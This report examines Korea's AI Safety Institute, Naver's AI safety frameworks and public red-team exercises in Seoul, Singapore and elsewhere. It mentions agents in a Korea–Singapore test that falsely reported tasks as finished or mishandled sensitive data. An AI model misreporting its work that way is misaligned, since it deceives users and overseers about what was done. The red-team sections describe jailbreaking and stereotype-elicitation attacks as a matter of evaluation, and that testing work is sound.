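AISI opened on 27 November 2024 as a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body under MSIT. Its director is Kim Myung-joo. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act after the institute opened. Article 12 of the Act gives the institute a basis in that law by allowing the science minister to operate an institute that researches AI risks, safety policy and evaluation methods and works with foreign counterparts.

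Much of AISI's work is testing. After a visit, 정 (2026) reports in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that staff check new Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities, including those relevant to cybersecurity and national security. They also test how AI agents behave when acting on their own. Kim argues that a fixed list of questions reveals little about an agent, so testers have to watch it work through a whole task in a virtual environment. In a cyberattack test, for instance, they would follow the model from finding a weakness to reaching its target. Such tests take longer than separate puzzles and need more computing power.

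AISI supplies evidence, and the company and the government decide whether to launch a system or restrict its functions. Kim said in November 2026 that AISI neither approves nor blocks launches, according to 김. He had not yet solved the problem of getting access to models before launch. Companies do not give AISI access just because it wants to run a test, and he hopes to secure it through diplomacy and new rules.

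The ministry that AISI belongs to also promotes Korean AI and chose Naver's consortium for the cybersecurity project. A harsh test result for a Korean developer could therefore embarrass the ministry, though this doesn't show that AISI's tests are biased.

### What consortium membership involves

Naver is one of the 24 companies, universities and institutes that founded the AI Safety Consortium by signing a memorandum to work with the Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Collaboration* page, the consortium's purpose is to carry out small, in-depth research projects, whose findings are meant to inform Korean and international safety norms. Under a proposed arrangement, the consortium would also pass information to the government and advise it on technology and policy, while the government would give the consortium policy direction.

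This description mentions no duty to submit a model for testing or to act on AISI's findings. Kim's complaint about access also suggests that membership does not give him access to members' models. Membership does give Naver a possible channel to the government besides K-Internet, one where it appears as a safety adviser.

Naver signed the memorandum, but there is little documentation of what else it has done as a member. ASF 2.0 (NAVER, 2026) lists AISI among the institutions Naver collaborates with but does not name a joint project or test. Naver may have contributed to unpublicised research.

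The table sets out the differences between membership, a company's report on its own tests, and an evaluation, because the first two are easy to mistake for the third.

| | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the consortium | Nobody. Membership involves no test of a member's models. | There are no results. | Nothing |
| Naver's evaluation of itself | Naver | Naver, which decides what to publish | Naver decides, with its board as the final authority. |
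| Evaluation by AISI | AISI, once the developer grants access | AISI and the developer, and the public unless the developer refuses | AISI cannot block a launch. The developer or the government may act on the evidence. |

The government's part in the last row is weak for now because of the grace period.

### Kakao's published evaluation and Naver's missing one

It is unclear whether AISI has evaluated a Naver model. In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the test items but gave no scores. ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) mentions one exception to this secrecy, Kakao's Kanana model. AISI evaluated it with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body, and presented the work as Korea's first AI safety evaluation.

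AISI may also have tested a Naver model in the state foundation-model project. Kim lists the project's safety evaluation as one of his institute's achievements, and Naver Cloud competed in the project until January 2026. But he did not name the teams, and AISI may have run the tests after Naver left. No AISI result for a Naver model is publicly known.

Kakao therefore has a named evaluation by a public body, which Naver is not known to have. Kakao also publishes its own tests. In August 2026, it reported that two small Kanana-2 models were safer than models of similar size from Google and Alibaba (변, 2026, *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다*). Kakao ran that comparison on an evaluation platform it built, so the result, like Naver's self-evaluation, deserves less weight than the one from AISI and TTA.

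On 15 June 2026, AISI published results from a joint test with Singapore's AI safety institute. The test examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Some agents did their tasks well but handled the data unsafely. Others reported a task as finished when they had not run the tool it required. According to ZDNet Korea, this was in effect the first time AISI had released a report with detailed figures and recommendations, though the report replaced the models' names with letters.

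Kim said that AISI would publish as much as possible from future evaluations unless the company refused, and that it might withhold a model's name at a company's request. Because developers can refuse to have bad results published, the published results will probably look better than the full set. ZDNet Korea also reports an industry view that AISI had kept its results private partly because they would expose the gap between Korean models and those of the large foreign companies. If so, AISI still has that reason to withhold results.

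OpenAI signed a memorandum with AISI on 17 June to share evaluation methods and jointly test for safety and false answers using AISI's Korean-language data. The next day, MSIT signed one with Anthropic that provides for adversarial testing of agents. The two foreign companies' agreements only plan for testing, but they describe it in more detail than anything Naver or AISI is known to have published about their work together.

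On 12 November, AISI and MSIT also launched a group of 80 volunteers from the public who report AI errors and risks. AISI verifies the reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. Naver could therefore receive AISI's findings about a service it never submitted for evaluation.

### The Seoul commitments and the first ASF

Naver's framework goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where Naver and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

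Naver also joined a broader corporate pledge. Naver and five other Korean firms later self-reported their progress on risk management, research and internal governance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"*.

Naver published the ASF on 17 June 2024, about four weeks after the summit, although some later accounts place its unveiling at the summit itself. The ASF (NAVER, 2024) divided AI risk into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse was the development of biochemical weapons.

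To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate "frontier AI" every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Because performance usually rises with scale, it allowed training computation to serve as an indicator. By that measure, a developer whose latest model took 10^24 operations to train would need early reviews at 6 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations as it scaled up. Both would come before the Act's threshold of 10^26, at which the extra safety duties in Article 32 could apply.

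Naver's evaluation schedule did not specify what the evaluators would test or which result would count as dangerous, and Naver did not commit to publishing the reviews. The schedule applied only to frontier AI, and Naver set no evaluation cycle for a category it called "hyperscale AI". Elsewhere in the document, it described its own language model as hyperscale, so it is unclear whether the schedule covered HyperCLOVA X. Korean companies use "hyperscale" loosely for any very large model, so Naver may not have meant to exempt its own.

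The rules on misuse were firmer. Naver sorted systems by whether their purpose was general or special and by how much they needed safety guardrails:

- A general-purpose system with little need for guardrails could go ahead, with monitoring afterwards.
- If a general-purpose system needed them, Naver would withhold it until it had taken further safety measures.
- A special-purpose system with little need for guardrails would be open only to authorised users.
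- Naver would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails.

### What ASF 2.0 changed

Naver published ASF 2.0 on 7 July 2026 and presented it at a safety forum in Seoul the next day. The framework now covers services as well as models. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*).

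Naver's assessments start from a grid of nine kinds of risk. The grid pairs each of three groups to protect (users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem") with each of three harms: threats to life and physical safety, economic harm, and unjust discrimination. It builds on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework but has no separate category for loss of control. The new framework also has no quarterly review or sixfold trigger.

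An impact matrix then determines how much Naver must do. The first question is whether the service belongs to the "special domain", which Naver ties to the areas of high-impact AI under the Act. Any other service is in the general domain, where the matrix looks at how widely people will use it. There are four outcomes:

- Special domain, high impact: "high" risk. Naver assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating the service's safety afterwards.
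- Special domain, low impact: "notable" risk. Naver sets safety measures in advance, with the dangers of the domain in mind.
- General domain, broad use: also "notable" risk. Naver sets measures in advance, allowing for the many purposes to which people may put the service.
- General domain, narrow use and low impact: "low" risk. Naver sets measures suited to the service, then responds to problems and makes improvements after launch.

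The matrix has no separate category for a narrow service with a high impact, such as a tool for a few hundred people that could cost each of them a lot of money. In its explanation, Naver groups every general service with a high expected impact under "notable", so such a tool would presumably go there.

The special domain roughly follows MSIT's two-step test for high-impact AI. A service that meets only the first step's criteria would be "notable", and one that meets both steps' criteria would be "high". Naver commits to an impact assessment before launching a "high" service, whereas Article 35 only requires operators to try to conduct one. If the two assessments cover the same issues, Naver has promised slightly more than the law requires.

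In March 2026 Naver also set up an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The teams that run services apply the framework, the center guides and supports them, and the board's risk management committee makes the final decision. Every service goes through a company-wide consultation process called CHEC 2.0, from planning until after launch. Naver describes the center as independent, and it may well be independent of the teams whose services it reviews, but it is part of the company.

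### AI Tab in the matrix

Naver launched AI Tab, a conversational search service, in full on 26 June 2026. It answers questions and can then help the user shop, find places and make bookings, according to 서울신문's *내일 8명 예약 가능한 종로 식당 추천해줘* (2026). Naver says it applied CHEC 2.0 to AI Tab from design to launch (박, *이용자 보호로 개념 확장*, 2026). The classification below uses AI Tab as a test case and is illustrative, not Naver's own.

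Search, shopping and restaurant bookings are outside the areas listed in the Act, so AI Tab belongs to the general domain. It is open to the public and handles many kinds of requests, so its use is broad. That makes it a "notable" risk, and Naver must set safety measures before launch.

The grid of nine risks helps Naver decide which measures to take. If AI Tab books a table for the wrong day, the user may suffer economic harm by losing a deposit, so Naver might require confirmation before any payment. If AI Tab keeps steering shoppers away from small merchants without good reason, it harms the service ecosystem and may also discriminate unjustly, so Naver might compare how often it recommends different kinds of merchant. A wrong answer about combining two medicines threatens the user's physical safety. Naver might therefore test AI Tab's answers to medical questions separately.

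Naver also planned to add a health agent in the second half of 2026. An agent that only found a clinic's opening hours would probably remain a "notable" risk. An agent that judged how urgently a patient needed treatment would move into the special domain with a high impact, and Naver would have to assess it before launch. Both agents could run on the same language model, which is Naver's main argument for assessing services.

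### Whether Naver should have dropped the model test

Naver's argument is sound but incomplete. A false answer does more damage in a medical service than in a film guide, and testing a model alone can't show where a company will use it. Services also increasingly combine Naver's models with those of other companies. Naver may not know how much computation went into an outside model, so the sixfold trigger would be hard to apply. Combining models can also create new risks, for example when one model misreads a web page and another acts on the mistake.

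Some kinds of loss of control also appear first in services. In a small example from the Korea–Singapore test, agents falsely reported finishing a task. An agent like AI Tab could falsely report making a booking, and a review of the service might catch it. Naver acknowledges in ASF 2.0 that agents act on their own within the authority users give them, and it promises to look for risks that need new definitions.

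The objection is that some dangers come from a model's abilities, regardless of the service it is used in. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even in an ordinary search service. In 2024 Naver treated such abilities as a special use and promised to keep them out of general services. The special domain now means areas such as hiring and health care, so a general chatbot that could help make a biological weapon would be rated a "notable" risk. The grid still includes the risk to life, but the framework doesn't require anyone to test for it whenever the model becomes much more capable.

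A framework organised around services also fits part of Naver's business poorly. Firms that buy access to HyperCLOVA X design their own services, so the main concern is what the model can do. The same is true of the cybersecurity model that Naver's consortium is building.

Dropping the schedule removed little that outsiders could have checked, since Naver never specified the loss-of-control test or said clearly which of its models it covered. Dropping the deployment rule is more serious. In the 2024 framework, two of the four outcomes for misuse required Naver to hold a system back, one of them without exception. None of the four outcomes in ASF 2.0 requires this. Naver still decides whether a service meets its safety standards, and its board could presumably stop a launch, but the company no longer states in advance when it would do so. Naver promised in Seoul to set such limits for severe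 risks, and the 2024 framework came closer to keeping that promise than ASF 2.0 does.

Naver could answer most of the objection by keeping its service reviews and adding a review of each major new model. For each model review, it would specify the tests and the result that would delay release. AISI already has tests for some of the relevant abilities.

### The September 2026 progress report

Naver published an *AI Safety Progress Report* on 16 September 2026 with examples of how it applies ASF 2.0 to its services, according to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026). *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다* (이데일리, 2026) gives the headline figures as 110 risks and 10,000 checks.

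If Naver had spread the checks evenly, each risk would have received about 91, and fewer in any one service. That is substantial testing, but the totals do not show how safe the services are. Ten thousand checks with few failures could mean that the services are safe or that the tests were easy. The number of failures, their severity and what Naver changed in response would be more informative.

The figures are Naver's own, and no outside body is known to have checked them. Naver and Kakao combine self-evaluation with outside verification, according to Newsway's *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로* (2026). In ASF 2.0, Naver commits to consulting independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions. These experts may catch mistakes that Naver's staff miss, but Naver has not committed to publishing or following their advice, so consulting them is not the same as an audit.

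## Naver in public red-team exercises

Naver's staff have attacked its models to test them, and in April 2024 members of the public did the same at a government red-team exercise in Seoul. In a red-team exercise, people test an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful or false output.

### Red team, public exercise, audit

Naver has run an internal red team since the first half of 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. The team bases its topics on Naver's own ethical principles, and Naver uses the model's answers and the team's ratings in further training. By August 2024, the team was regularly testing HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, factual errors and copyright infringement, according to a company blog post (NAVER, 2024).

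A public exercise brings in other attackers, and an audit also takes the rules and the findings out of the company's hands.

| | Who attacks | Who sets the rules | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | The company's staff | The company | The company |
| Public exercise | Volunteers or invited experts | The organisers, sometimes with help from the companies under test | The organisers, who decide what to share and publish |
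| Independent audit | Testers with no stake in the result | The auditor, or a standard the company did not write | The company and those who rely on the audit, such as a regulator or the public |

An audit is more useful to outsiders than a company's own red-teaming, even if the auditor's attackers are no more skilled, because the auditor can choose tests the company might avoid and report bad results.

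### The challenge of April 2024

MSIT hosted the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge on 11 and 12 April 2024 at COEX, a convention centre in Seoul. Smart City Korea's *Gen AI Korea 2024 생성형 AI 레드팀 챌린지* (2024), a notice on a government website, lists two organisers, a council for promoting very large AI models and TTA, the standards body that later evaluated Kakao's model with AISI. Participants attacked the models on the first day, and the second day was a conference on AI safety.

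NAVER's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024), the company's own account, puts attendance at more than a thousand, while Asia Business Daily reports that about 700 citizens tested the models. Both figures could be right if Naver's includes people who attended without testing. The participants held about 20,000 conversations with four Korean models from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. Naver entered its chatbot, CLOVA X.

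The exercise covered seven categories:

- violations of human rights, including privacy
- disinformation, which here meant any false answer
- inconsistency, such as a model contradicting itself
- help with cyberattacks
- bias and discrimination
- illegal content
- jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's guardrails

These categories overlap, since people usually bypass the guardrails to get content that belongs to another category. Naver does not explain how the organisers counted such cases.

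Naver's account gives only one percentage: "42% of the total attacks triggered the LLMs to produce wrong information." This looks more like the share of attempts aimed at false information than a success rate, because Naver gives the figure in answer to a question about where participants concentrated their attacks, and then names bias and discrimination as the second most frequent type. Read literally, the sentence means that 42 per cent of all attacks succeeded in drawing out a false answer, or about 8,400 successes if each conversation counts as one attack.

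If the figure refers to attempts, a success rate of one in ten would mean the models gave 840 false answers, while nine in ten would mean 7,560. The organisers' results would settle this, but neither they nor MSIT are known to have published any.

### Naver as partner and test subject

Naver was the event's principal partner and one of the four companies tested. Kim Yuwon, the chief executive of Naver Cloud, gave opening remarks, and Ha Jung-woo opened the second day with a keynote on Naver's approach to safety. At Naver's booth, visitors queued to do a crossword with help from CLOVA X.

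Naver has been unclear about who ran the exercise. In its 2024 safety framework, it wrote that "we held" the exercise, although the ministry hosted it. In its account of the event, it wrote that "we invited" professionals from finance, health care and law to improve the assessment of false answers. If "we" meant Naver, the company helped choose people who assessed its own model. But "we" may have meant all the organizers, so the phrase is weak evidence that Naver controlled the judging. A published list of the judges and who appointed them would have settled the question.

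There are still good reasons to involve companies. The four models were already public, so the organisers did not need private access, but it is easier to arrange for hundreds of people to attack them at once if the developers cooperate. Naver also had three years of red-teaming experience. Developers can fix only the faults they know about, and it is simpler to tell them about faults when they are taking part.

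The public got little in return. Naver published no score for any of the four models, and there is no sign that the exercise obliged the companies to fix what participants found. In its account, Naver mentions the need for accurate and unbiased training data but describes no specific fault it corrected in CLOVA X.

Naver did publish a safety score that month, from its own evaluation. Its technical report on HyperCLOVA X gave the model an average of 67.32 on measures of truthfulness and bias, six or seven points above Meta's Llama 2. Readers still could not see how the model had compared with SK Telecom's in the public red-team exercise.

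Companies might refuse to take part if they expected a public ranking, which probably explains some of the silence. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving each developer a few months to fix the faults, then retesting the model and publishing both scores.

### Singapore, where Naver sent attackers

Seven months later, Naver was on the attacking side of a red-team exercise. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a regional challenge with Humane Intelligence, a US non-profit. Participants from nine Asian countries tested how readily language models repeat stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists four models, from AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta.

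South Korea's team placed third, behind China and India. Its members came from Seoul National University, the science university KAIST and Naver, according to Seoul National University's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024). Each country sent five attackers and one annotator, who checked the conversations the attackers flagged. According to IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025), the organisers gave points for drawing out the most harmful replies with the fewest prompts, and for range, analysis and originality. Third place therefore reflects the team's skill at finding faults in other companies' models and is not evidence about the safety of HyperCLOVA X.

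Naver also had a less visible role as South Korea's "partner institute". It was the only company among the nine partners; the rest were universities, research institutes and public bodies. The partners helped IMDA find experts, who decided which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries. The Korean experts chose gender, geography and physical appearance. IMDA plans to turn the data into benchmarks, so Naver may have helped shape a test later used on its own models. Its influence was probably small, but it came earlier than comments on a finished test would.

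The in-person event produced 1,335 successful attacks, about 30 per attacker. Participants needed one prompt for 86.1 per cent of the attacks, although IMDA had told participants to write as ordinary users would. This is partly because the scoring rewarded short exchanges, which are easier to turn into benchmarks.

Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the successes, even though the timetable in the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) shows that half of the four-hour contest was in English only. The Korean team was among those that found it easier to get harmful replies in their own language. It also complained that some models lacked basic facts about Korea's conservative parties and gave stereotyped answers about its liberal ones. IMDA warns that the participants' language skills affected the split between English and regional languages, and treats its findings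 as "indicative signals".

Naver could cite these results to argue for sovereign AI, since they suggest that foreign models are less careful in Korean. But they do not show that a Korean model would do better, because nobody tested one.

IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026, this time testing whether AI applications leak data they should protect. More than 80 people from 14 countries attacked simulated applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists Naver AI Lab as the Korean partner institute and AISI as an observer. Japan's partner was its own AI safety institute. AISI could have filled the same role for South Korea, but Naver kept it. IMDA does not explain the choice, though Naver's experience from 2024 may explain it.

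### Korean events in 2025 and 2026

Naver is not known to have taken part in any red-team exercise that the Korean government ran or sponsored in 2025 or 2026. The record is incomplete, however, and some of the events tested something else.

The nearest successor to the 2024 challenge took place in March 2025 at MWC, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. SelectStar, a Korean AI-testing company and a partner in the 2024 event, ran the platform, and MSIT and AISI were among the sponsors. VentureSquare's *SelectStar to Host 'Global AI Red Team Challenge' at MWC 2025* lists models from LG Uplus, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, but none from Naver. SelectStar returned to the fair in 2026 with about 130 participants and models from SK Telecom, LG Uplus, AT&T and others. VentureSquare's *SelectStar to Host Global AI Red Team Challenge at MWC 2026* (2026) again lists no Naver model, which is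 unsurprising at a telecoms fair. The 2026 event was also confidential, so the public would have learned little about Naver's model even if it had been included.

In July 2026 the Financial Security Institute, a member of Naver's cybersecurity consortium, included a red-team challenge in a training camp. SelectStar ran this challenge too, and KakaoBank sponsored the camp, according to 이데일리's *셀렉트스타, ‘2026 금융보안 AI 아카데미 캠프’서 레드팀 챌린지 운영* (2026). Naver does not appear in the announcement.

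MSIT's largest recent event of this sort was a hacking-defence contest that awarded its prizes on 2 December 2026. It drew 260 teams, and the final used four Korean AI models. *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026) does not name the models, but one may have been Naver's. The contest ranked security teams on how well they used AI to defend against attacks and how well they protected AI systems, so using HyperCLOVA X in the final would not amount to a safety test of the model.

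### What 20,000 conversations can show

Public red-team exercises are good at proving that a fault exists. One transcript of a chatbot explaining how to stalk someone is enough, however well the chatbot performs on average. Participants in 2024 found a model that called vaccines safe and effective and then said they were ineffective. Naver does not identify the model, so the finding is a useful warning about Korean chatbots in general but does not establish whether CLOVA X has this fault.

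The 42 per cent figure has the same weakness, even on the literal reading. If each of the four models had 5,000 conversations, and 8,400 of those 20,000 conversations produced false answers, Naver's model could have failed in none of its conversations or in all of them. Both extremes are absurd, but the published total doesn't rule them out.

Rare faults are harder still to find. If 42 per cent of the conversations concerned false information, 11,600 were left for the other six categories. An even split would give each model about 480 conversations per category. A fault that appeared once in a thousand such conversations would then have about a 62 per cent chance of never showing up, though it would affect many conversations on a service with millions of users.

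A per-model score from such an event also would not measure how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, since the participants were trying to make it fail. A fair ranking would need similar effort against each model and judges who applied the same standard. It would also need repeated attempts, because a model can answer the same prompt harmlessly once and harmfully the next time, as IMDA found in 2024.

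Published accounts can disagree even about which model was tested. IMDA lists the Llama model in its 2024 challenge as having 70 billion parameters, while the University of Tokyo's report describes a version with one billion. IMDA ran the event and is more likely to be right, but a developer trying to reproduce a fault needs to know the exact version.

The April 2024 exercise tested CLOVA X only in conversation, and only the version available that day. It could not have shown whether an agent such as AI Tab makes bookings safely. That requires a test of whole tasks, such as AISI's.
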